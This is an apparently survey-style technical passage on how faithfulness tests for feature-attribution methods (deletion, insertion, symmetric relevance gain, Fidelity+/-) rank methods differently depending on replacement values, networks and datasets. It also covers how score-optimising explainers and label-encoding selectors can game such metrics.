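The best ranking can depend on the replacement value even when the model is linear. Take $f(a, b) = 0.2a + b$ at the input $(10, 1)$. Saliency scores the features by their weights, 0.2 and 1, and ranks $b$ first. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives 2 and 1, which puts $a$ first. RISE, occlusion with zero, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference also rank $a$ first.

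Picard and colleagues state two propositions about the deletion score of linear models. This score is the sum of the outputs after each removal, and lower is better. If the tester sets features to zero, the methods that multiply weight by value get the best possible score. If the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1, saliency does. The first proposition is correct, but the second reverses the order, as the first two rows of this table show.

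| What happens to a removed feature | Change in output from $a$ | Change in output from $b$ | Score, $a$ first | Score, $b$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −2 | −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Noise with mean 0.5 added | +0.1 | +0.5 | 3.1 + 3.6 = 6.7 | 3.5 + 3.6 = 7.1 |
| Replaced by noise with mean 0.5 | −1.9 | −0.5 | 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 |
| Replaced by averages of 9 and 0 | −0.2 | −1 | 2.8 + 1.8 = 4.6 | 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8 |

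Setting a feature to zero changes the output more for $a$, while adding noise changes it more for $b$, so the order of the effects by size reverses. But the noise raises the output, and a low deletion score is better, so the tester should still start with $a$, which raises it less. Saliency's order gives the worst possible score here. The printed proofs omit a minus sign in the case of zero, where it doesn't affect the conclusion, and then draw the same conclusion for noise, where the output moves the other way. The second proposition would hold if the noise lowered the features, or if the test measured the size of each change regardless of direction.

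The experiments also differ from the proposition because they replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. The third row shows that replacing pixels with noise favours $a$ in this example.

Their broader claim is still right. Replacing feature $i$ with a value $r_i$ lowers the output of a linear model by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the weight, so the best order depends on $r_i$. In the last row, the tester replaces each feature with its average over some dataset, 9 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The input's value of 10 for $a$ is close to that average, so the best order starts with $b$. For a linear model, $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ is also the score that Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ with reference $r$, so the method is guaranteed the best test result when its reference matches the tester's replacement values.

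### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, argue that much of the disagreement between rankings disappears if the tester runs the test twice, once removing the most influential parts first and once the least influential first, and combines the results. They illustrate the disagreement with three attribution methods and two ways of replacing the removed parts. One inserts patches from other training photographs, and the other uses a diffusion model to generate content that matches the surroundings.

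| Place | Other photographs, most influential first | Other photographs, least influential first | Diffusion, most influential first | Diffusion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | Relevance propagation | Saliency | Saliency | Relevance propagation |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

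Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last, and changing either the replacement value or the removal order is enough to switch its position.

Their explanation compares each attribution with a random ranking. Let $R$ be the area under the output curve when the tester removes patches in random order, $M$ the area when the most influential go first, and $L$ the area when the least influential go first. A good attribution has a low $M$ and a high $L$, so its two advantages over a random ranking are $R - M$ and $L - R$. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the first advantage cannot exceed $R$ and the second cannot exceed $1 - R$. With a harsh replacement for which $R = 0.1$, removing the most influential patches first can separate the methods by at most 0.1, because the output collapses almost immediately under any ranking. Removing the least influential first gives a good method an advantage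 of up to 0.9 over the random ranking. A gentle replacement with a high $R$ has the opposite effect.

The symmetric relevance gain is the sum of the two advantages:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

$R$ cancels out, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Removing the least influential parts first produces the same images as inserting the most influential parts first, so the measure equals the insertion score minus the deletion score when both use the same replacement value.

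Blücher and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet images. They used 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50. These produced 17 different rankings when the most influential patches were replaced first, 23 when the least influential were replaced first, and 7 with the combined measure. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

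The scores themselves also varied less across set-ups. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0110 for $R - M$, 0.0128 for $L - R$ and 0.0005 for their sum, so the standard deviation fell from about 0.11 to 0.02. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two advantages. A set-up that raises relevance propagation's advantage in one removal order lowers it in the other by almost the same amount, so adding the two cancels most of the effect.

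The choice of replacement affected $R$ most, with a typical effect of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for patch shape. Researchers who want a stable comparison should therefore vary the replacement before they try to improve the segmentation.

### Whether the combined measure works more widely

Picard and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve attribution methods and ten replacement values. They report that the combined measure was as unstable as insertion and deletion, and suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove enough information.

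That explanation is doubtful because the earlier study did include a harsh replacement. Patches from other photographs made the output for the original class fall steeply. But the two groups measure removal differently. Pasting a patch of a duck over a dog lowers the output for "dog" but may leave the network's logits high overall, which Picard and colleagues would count as poor removal.

The number of methods probably matters too, because twelve methods form 66 pairs while six form only 15, giving closely matched methods many more chances to swap places. Counting distinct rankings treats a swap between fifth and sixth place the same as a complete reversal. Computing the rank correlation between set-ups for both experiments would show whether the results really conflict.

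The two groups also disagree about generated fillings. Blücher and colleagues treat a high $R$ as a sign that the network handles the altered images reliably, and the diffusion model had the highest $R$. They also compared the diffusion model with a vision transformer that can leave out patches and so needs no replacement. The output fell at nearly the same rate with both, which is good evidence that the generated patches do not confuse the network. But a high $R$ can also mean that the filling restored the information the tester meant to remove, as with the snow behind the husky. A tester who replaced every pixel with itself would get the highest possible $R$ and learn nothing. $R$ is useful for describing a set-up, but a high $R$ should not be the only reason for choosing a replacement.

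As Rong and colleagues found with ROAD, simpler fillings that blend into their surroundings can also make the two removal orders agree more often.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, provide a little evidence for the combined measure. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, they subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, using noise, zero and blur in turn as the replacement. Three methods kept the same order each time. They train their own method, Ra-NEM, to score well on the insertion and deletion curves with the same three replacements. The last column comes from their main experiment on the same network, where they used blur for insertion and zero for deletion, as is common.

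| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

RISE beats Integrated Gradients with each single replacement value but clearly loses to it with the mixed pair. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable and do not discuss this reversal.

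The table also lets us calculate the score with the replacements swapped, using zero for insertion and blur for deletion. The single-replacement scores for zero and blur contain the same four areas as the two mixed scores, so the two pairs of scores have the same sum. If the images and settings were the same throughout, the swapped score is $0.267 + 0.198 - 0.253 = 0.212$ for RISE and $0.191 + 0.160 - 0.332 = 0.019$ for Integrated Gradients. The lead of 0.079 for Integrated Gradients would become a lead of 0.193 for RISE.

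When the two scores use different replacements, $R$ no longer cancels, and a method can gain from doing especially well with one replacement in one removal order. Anyone subtracting the scores should therefore use the same replacement for both. Ra-NEM leads in every version, including the swapped one, where it would score 0.259.

### Averages and individual images

A ranking of attribution methods can be stable on average and still be a poor predictor of the ranking on the next image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with a method from psychological testing that measures whether different judges rate the same people alike. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods.

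The study tested four attribution methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The methods were saliency, gradient × input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer. An edge detector served as a control. The study replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the mean colour or random colours. It also tested a correlation measure, which removes pixels one at a time and compares the changes in output with the attribution scores.

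They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ measures how much the images' rankings differ, and $D_e$ measures how much random rankings would differ. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The following values exclude the edge detector, and those for the removal tests use all 100 removals.

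| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel effects | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in any version of the experiment was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which most images ranked low.

The average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. If method A beats method B on 55% of 10,000 images, the standard error of that percentage is about 0.5 points, so A's advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the better method would differ between two randomly chosen images almost half the time, and alpha would be only about 0.01. The average is therefore useful to a developer choosing one method for a whole system, but of little help to a doctor looking at a single scan.

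Even the average rankings depended on the test. With the most relevant pixels removed first, gradient × input did best with the mean colour and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. With the least relevant removed first, the order was roughly reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition came out on top. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of even colour. Painting these areas with the mean colour removes little information, so both do well when the least relevant pixels go first. Painting over the pixels along an edge, on the other hand, may only change its contrast and leave the edge visible.
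- Gradient × input and DeepSHAP produce negative scores, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first means removing the supposed evidence against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for the output to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than random.

They also compared the two removal orders image by image, and for DeepSHAP the average drops in output had a correlation of 0.77. A large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first, so the images with the best scores in one test tended to have the worst in the other. This is likely because the network's output on some images falls whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting one drop from the other, as the symmetric relevance gain does, cancels some of this shared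 effect.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* also uses Krippendorff's alpha to check whether a measure ranks methods consistently across images. To find redundant measures, it correlates their scores for each attribution method and averages the correlations. Fragile images can inflate these correlations too, so two correlated measures may still rank the attribution methods differently.

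Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one small network, not as a general finding. The results do show that a benchmark should report the spread across images as well as the average.

### Other networks and image datasets

Møller and colleagues also compared attribution methods on four ImageNet networks, using the same 1,000 images and the same mixed measure. For the eight methods with results on all four networks, the rank correlation between two networks ranges from 0.67 (ConvNeXt and a vision transformer) to −0.17 (the vision transformer and VGG16, an older convolutional network). The average over the six pairs is 0.31.

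RISE ranked first of the eight methods on VGG16 but sixth on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Integrated Gradients ranked second on the vision transformer but sixth on ResNet50. Møller and colleagues suggest that methods that produce smooth maps suit older convolutional networks better than networks that process images in patches. If so, part of the disagreement between rankings reflects real differences in how the methods perform on each network, and a better test would not remove it. The mixed pair of replacements may explain another part.

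Nine of the 28 pairs of methods kept the same order on all four networks, compared with an expected 3.5 if each ranking were random. On every network, Ra-NEM beat Integrated Gradients and RISE beat saliency. A few of the nine are less convincing. For example, Integrated Gradients beat saliency by only 0.397 to 0.396 on ResNet50.

Chen and colleagues introduced FANS and compared it with Integrated Gradients, IDGI, saliency, occlusion and LIME. The IROF rankings of these six methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have a correlation of 0.94. These two datasets are very similar, since both contain small greyscale images and were tested with the same type of network. The rankings on CIFAR10 differ more, with a correlation of 0.60 with MNIST and 0.66 with Fashion-MNIST.

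Infidelity ranks the same six methods even more consistently across datasets. Its rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are identical, and both have a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on CIFAR10. This consistency can come from a bias, since infidelity is sensitive to the scale of the attribution scores. A method whose scores are far too large on one dataset probably has the same problem on the others, so it ranks low on all of them. Consistency is therefore not a good reason to prefer infidelity. Within a single dataset, the correlation between the infidelity and IROF rankings is only 0.54 to 0.71.

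A larger change in the type of image may require different measures. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten measures and five attribution methods on three sets of satellite and aerial images. They note that most of these measures were developed for ordinary photographs and may not suit such scenes. In an aerial image of a forest, for instance, almost every patch shows trees, so removing the highest-ranked tenth of the image may barely affect the prediction, even if the attribution is correct.

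### Rankings on graphs

Rankings of attribution methods on graphs can change even when the network, the dataset and the name of the measure stay the same. In Amara and colleagues' experiments, deleting edges produced a different set of top three methods than setting their weights to zero did on five of six datasets. Switching between these two ways of removing an edge is the closest equivalent to changing the replacement value of a pixel.

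Choosing between Fidelity+ and Fidelity− can affect rankings even more. In Yuan and colleagues' results for BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer had the best Fidelity− but a worse Fidelity+ than random selection. Both results can be correct, but a paper that reported only one could present PGExplainer as either the best method or a failure.

Chen and colleagues' results again allow a rough calculation of agreement between datasets. The table gives the rank correlations between datasets for the Fidelity+ scores of seven methods: FANS, saliency, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, CFGNExplainer and CF². The last column leaves out FANS, which came first on all three datasets.

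| Datasets | Seven methods | Without FANS |
|---|---|---|
| BACommunity and Citeseer | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Citeseer and Pubmed | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| BACommunity and Pubmed | 0.06 | −0.54 |

Apart from the winner, the ranking on one graph poorly predicts the ranking on another. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because the tests seem to have used only 40 to 60 nodes each. With 60 nodes, a Fidelity+ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is enough to reorder several methods. But chance cannot explain the larger changes. Integrated Gradients has a Fidelity+ of 0.67 on BACommunity, 0.52 on Citeseer and 0.03 on Pubmed, where CFGNExplainer reaches 0.38.

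The dataset type may explain part of this. The classes in BACommunity depend on small patterns of edges. In a citation network such as Pubmed, a paper's own text can be enough to predict its subject, so removing the most important edges may not change the prediction. High Fidelity+ scores then go mainly to methods that search for the few edges that can flip a prediction, as CFGNExplainer does.

### Pairs of methods that keep their order

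A benchmark's most reliable result is usually a comparison between two methods that comes out the same way in every set-up. In Blücher and colleagues' example with three methods, all four set-ups rank relevance propagation above saliency, and only the position of Integrated Gradients changes. A benchmark could report the first comparison as settled for that network and leave the position of Integrated Gradients open. This gives up a complete ranking but keeps the part that other researchers are likely to reproduce.

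Agreement on a ranking is stronger evidence when it holds across more set-ups. If the order of two methods were random and independent in each set-up, it would still be the same across three set-ups a quarter of the time, and across ten about 0.2% of the time. Real set-ups are not independent. Black and grey patches, for example, damage an image in similar ways, so testing one plain colour, one type of noise and one realistic filling is more informative than testing three colours.

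For a claim that one method is more faithful than another on a given image classifier, the following conditions are reasonable:

- The order holds for several kinds of replacement, with the result for each one reported separately. An average can hide a reversal.
- The tester removes parts in both orders with the same replacement value and reports both areas, along with the area for a random ranking.
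- The difference is clear when the tester compares the two methods on the same images, and the report gives the share of images on which each method wins.

On graphs, the tester should replace the first condition with several kinds of removal, compared at equal explanation sizes, and report Fidelity+ and Fidelity− separately. A claim about more than one classifier needs results from several networks and datasets, preferably of different types.

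If a comparison holds for only one replacement value, the claim should cover only that value. For example, a tester can say that one method is better at finding the pixels that lower a particular ResNet50's output when replaced with grey. This may be all an engineer needs to know if grey patches resemble a real fault, such as a blocked camera lens.

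## What a high score rewards

An attribution method can get the highest score on a removal test under every replacement value and still describe the network badly, if a high score depends on something other than a good description. Methods that researchers designed to maximise the score show most clearly what it depends on.

### Methods that optimise the score

Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, relies on a simple property of the insertion test. The score is the average output over all steps of the curve, so the output at one randomly chosen step equals the score on average. Let $x_k(a)$ be the image in which only the top $k$ of $d$ pixels are visible, ranked by the attribution $a$. Then

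$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_k(a)) = \mathbb{E}_{k}\bigl[f(x_k(a))\bigr],$$

where $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $d$. In the earlier example with four patches, inserting them in the better order gave outputs of 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.625. Drawing one of these steps at random also gives 0.625 on average. The full curve for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 steps, but Ra-NEM's training uses only six per image:

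1. A second network reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a score for each pixel. The classifier itself does not change.
2. The training procedure adds random noise to the scores and keeps the top $k$ pixels for a random $k$. The noise lets pixels with similar scores trade places.
3. It replaces the other pixels with zero, blur or noise and runs the classifier.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

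Each pixel is either kept or replaced, and this binary choice has no useful derivative, so the last step uses the derivative of a smooth approximation. After training on 10,000 images, Ra-NEM ranks the pixels of a new image in about 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

The following scores are insertion minus deletion on four ImageNet networks. Insertion starts from a blurred image, and deletion sets pixels to zero. IBA finds the important parts of an image by limiting how much information can pass through each part. NEMt trains a network to select a set of important pixels without ranking them.

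| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

IBA's average leaves out the vision transformer, but Ra-NEM also leads IBA on the three networks that both cover, by 0.490 to 0.455. Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because it predicts a ranking for each new image instead of optimising one, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area. Its score also varies between training runs. Five further runs for ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results but above RISE.

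In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) search directly for the best removal order. Trying every order is impractical, since even 16 patches have about 21 trillion orders, so their method, TRACE, uses simulated annealing. It starts with some order of the patches and repeatedly swaps two of them. It keeps the swaps that improve the score and, early in the search, some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck at an order that no single swap improves.

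TRACE's removal order was compared with a bound that no order can beat at any step. For each $k$, the bound is the lowest output that removing $k$ patches can produce, found by trying every set of $k$ patches. With 16 patches there are only 65,536 sets to try, and TRACE's curve almost coincided with the bound. Each method's score is its symmetric relevance gain added up over the removal steps. With 49 patches on ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on the replacement value. Grad-CAM, the best existing method, scored between 16.2 and 17.4, only about half of what TRACE shows is possible.

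*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHA, a network trained on the deletion and insertion scores together. AHA takes its image features from a large pretrained vision model instead of the classifier. During training, it replaces exact sorting with a soft version in which a region can be, for example, 70% in first place and 30% in second. A user can refine the result for a single image with a few more training steps on that image. On a vision transformer, AHA scored 0.473 without refinement and 0.527 with three refinement steps. The best older method, TIS, which leaves out subsets of the image's patches, scored 0.496.

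Graph explainers also use losses close to the measures used to evaluate them. GNNExplainer minimises $-\log f(G^m)_y$, where $G^m$ is the masked graph and $y$ the predicted class. Since the prediction on the whole graph is fixed, lowering this loss also lowers Fidelity−. CF²'s second loss, computed with the selected edges removed, corresponds to Fidelity+. FANS's objective matches both measures.

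However, a matching loss does not guarantee a good score. In Yuan and colleagues' results for BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's Fidelity− was hardly better than that of random edges. One likely reason is that GNNExplainer optimises a soft mask, which can keep every edge at reduced strength, while the test keeps some edges and deletes the rest. Ra-NEM trains with binary masks, which Møller and colleagues note could also suit graphs and text, where partial removal is not well defined.

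### Whether the best-scoring map is faithful

The argument for optimising the score is that if the insertion and deletion curves define faithfulness, the map with the best curves is the most faithful one, and optimisation is the direct way to find it. Møller and colleagues state as an assumption that the curves define faithfulness. Wang and Wang add that an optimised map has a clear meaning, because masking the highlighted area changes the prediction and keeping it preserves the prediction.

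The objection is that an optimiser finds anything that lowers the output, including reactions to strange images that played no part in the original prediction. For example, suppose a classifier recognises a boat by its hull, but blackening a few thin strips of sky makes the picture look like a fence and the score for "boat" collapses. A deletion order that removes those strips first gets an excellent deletion score, although the classifier did not use the sky to recognise the boat. Most attribution methods would be unlikely to find the strips, but an optimiser searches for such effects.

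Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier's design, so AHA ranks square regions of varying size during training and penalises isolated peaks in the map. Wang and Wang found that the best removal order for a photograph of a crane became noisier as the patches got smaller, which they attribute to out-of-distribution images. Some of the noise may come from an incomplete search, since TRACE makes 5,000 attempts to improve the order, while 196 patches have 19,110 possible swaps. The check against the bound used only 16 patches.

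The two sides are partly answering different questions. The strips of sky correctly show which change would affect the output most, but they don't explain why the classifier labeled the intact photograph a boat.

Changing the replacement value can reveal the problem, since a ranking that exploits one kind of damage should do worse under another. Møller and colleagues trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with only one replacement value each. On the usual test, which uses blur and zero, the version trained only with noise scored 0.465, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three. The noise-only version was trained with neither of the test's replacements, so this is good evidence that Ra-NEM's score does not depend on the particular effects of one replacement value.

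The evidence is less favourable for MDA, an earlier method that optimises the order and size of patch changes separately for each image. Schinagl and colleagues compared it with AHA (without refinement) and TIS on the same vision transformer. MDA's own test uses a blur adapted to each image for insertion and black for deletion.

| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, MDA's settings, 5,000 images | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
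| ROAD, same 5,000 images | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| Insertion minus deletion, average of black, mean colour and blur, 50,000 images | 0.473 | 0.456 | 0.496 |

MDA beats TIS only under its own settings. Of the two reversals, the one under ROAD is more informative because the images are the same, so part of MDA's lead seems to come from how the test fills in the removed parts of the image. AHA keeps a narrow lead over TIS under ROAD but loses it in the third test.

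The order an optimiser finds depends even on which output it optimises. On ResNet-18 with the first of the three replacement values, TRACE scored 31.7 on probabilities when it optimised probabilities, but 25.0 when it optimised logits. Each order is close to the best possible for its own test, yet the two give different explanations of the same predictions.

Randomising the classifier's weights is a weaker check. Møller and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.051 between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomisation, so the maps changed almost completely. They conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the classifier works and has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the object. But Ra-NEM reads the classifier's internal features, which random weights scramble, so its maps would also change if it had learned only to outline objects from those features. The test cannot detect exploitation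 either, because strips of sky that disrupt a trained classifier are unlikely to disrupt a random one.

To run the same test on AHA, a tester would first have to retrain it on the randomised classifier. Without refinement, AHA computes a map from only the image and the class, without running the classifier, so randomising the weights would otherwise leave the map unchanged. Schinagl and colleagues do not report such a test. They found that AHA's maps match object outlines well, but this is evidence of plausibility, and much of the match may come from the pretrained vision model.

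The most direct check is to test a method on a classifier that is known to rely on a particular feature. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied a version of AHA trained on the original classifier. Without refinement, the maps highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. Over five refinement steps, the maps shifted towards it. Optimising the score can therefore reveal a feature that the classifier uses. The evidence consists of example maps, though, and measuring recall of the circle over many images would show how often this works.

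### Encoding the prediction in the selection

Some methods train the explainer together with the classifier that tests it. In L2X and INVASE, a selector chooses a few features of each input, and a predictor sees only those features and predicts the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) shows that the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of features, so high accuracy may not mean that the chosen features are sufficient.

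Take four features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The class is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and 0 if they match. Training maximises the average log-probability of the correct class minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each selected feature. Three selectors compare as follows:

| Features the selector shows | Accuracy | Training objective | Accuracy with an independent predictor |
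|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 100% | $-2\lambda$ | 100% |
| $x_3$ for class 0, $x_4$ for class 1 | 100% | $-\lambda$ | 50% |
| Nothing for class 0, $x_3$ for class 1 | 100% | $-\lambda/2$ | 50% |

The selection that doesn't encode the label in its choice of features has the worst objective value. In the second row, the predictor learns that a visible $x_3$ means class 0 and a visible $x_4$ means class 1, whatever their values. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best selector of this type never shows more than one feature.

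The last column uses their remedy, EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on random selections, with each feature having a 50% chance of being visible. As in F-Fidelity's fine-tuning on random gaps, the choice of features then carries no information about the class, so the predictor cannot learn the code.

On MNIST, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image. With EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about as good as guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. The accuracy of REAL-X, which trains its own predictor on random selections, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

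A milder form of encoding leaves out features that decide which other features matter. Suppose a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's survival. A selector can use the blood test to choose the more useful image and show the predictor only that image. The predictor can infer the test result from the choice, so the explanation omits a feature that matters for every patient. In three artificial datasets with this structure, L2X selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

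The proof does not apply to Ra-NEM, AHA or TRACE, because their classifier stays fixed and cannot learn a code. Retraining the classifier on the selected features makes this possible, as Jethani and colleagues point out for ROAR, where the pattern of removed features can reveal the class.

EVAL-X does not catch every case. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of text classifiers from the predicted label and the words most typical of that label, without examining how the classifier used those words. On a set of film reviews, ten-word explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of up to 83.7%, above the level that would flag encoding. For example, if the classifier predicts "positive" for a mixed review, the procedure might select "wonderful" and skip "dull". An independent predictor that sees "wonderful" will also predict "positive", even if the classifier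 relied on something else.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) provides the missing general definition of encoding. It uses conditional dependence to identify predictive power beyond what the values in the explanation can supply. In the example with four features, the selector's choice of $x_3$ reveals the class completely, even though the value of $x_3$ carries no information about the class.

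### What one ranking cannot express

Even without encoding or strange images, a single ranking may be unable to describe what the network uses. Suppose a photograph shows a boat and its reflection. The reflection alone gives a recognisable but weak picture of the whole boat, while the bow or the stern alone shows very little. The classifier's output for "boat" depends on which parts are visible:

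| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.5 |
| Bow | 0.1 |
| Stern | 0.1 |
| Reflection and either half of the boat | 0.6 |
| Bow and stern | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The best single part is the reflection, but the best pair is the bow and stern. The two halves of the boat interact, and the reflection becomes redundant once both are visible. A ranking's top two parts must include its top one, so no ranking can give both the best single part and the best pair.

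Ranking the reflection first gives outputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.67. Ranking it last gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.63. The first ranking therefore scores higher on the insertion test, even though its top two parts give an output of 0.6 and the second ranking's top two give 0.9. If the reflection with half a boat gave 0.4 instead of 0.6, the first average would fall to 0.60 and the second ranking would score higher. Choosing the best set at each size would give 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.77, which no ranking can reach.

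Møller and colleagues state the condition that rules out such cases. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that best preserves the output. The condition, called monotonicity, is

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad \text{for every } n.$$

A ranking can give the best set at every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one. In that case, the ranking with the highest insertion score does so. The condition holds whenever each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which others are present. The boat example violates it, because $T_1^*$ contains only the reflection and $T_2^*$ contains only the bow and stern. The graph with two copies of a motif, either of which is enough, shows a related limit.

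Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models. They reply that Ra-NEM does not need it to run, and that any method that produces a single map per image assumes some ordering of the features. The alternative to a single map is to report a different one for each explanation size.

Wang and Wang's experiment gives some idea of how much using a single ranking worsens the score. Their bound allows a different set of patches at each step, so a single order can reach it only if some of the best sets are nested. With 16 large patches on ResNet-18, TRACE almost reached the bound, so using one order worsened the score very little. The best sets may still not have been nested, because very different sets can produce similar outputs. The orders for removing the most relevant and the least relevant patches first also differed, so one map may not be able to show both what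 is necessary and what is sufficient equally well.
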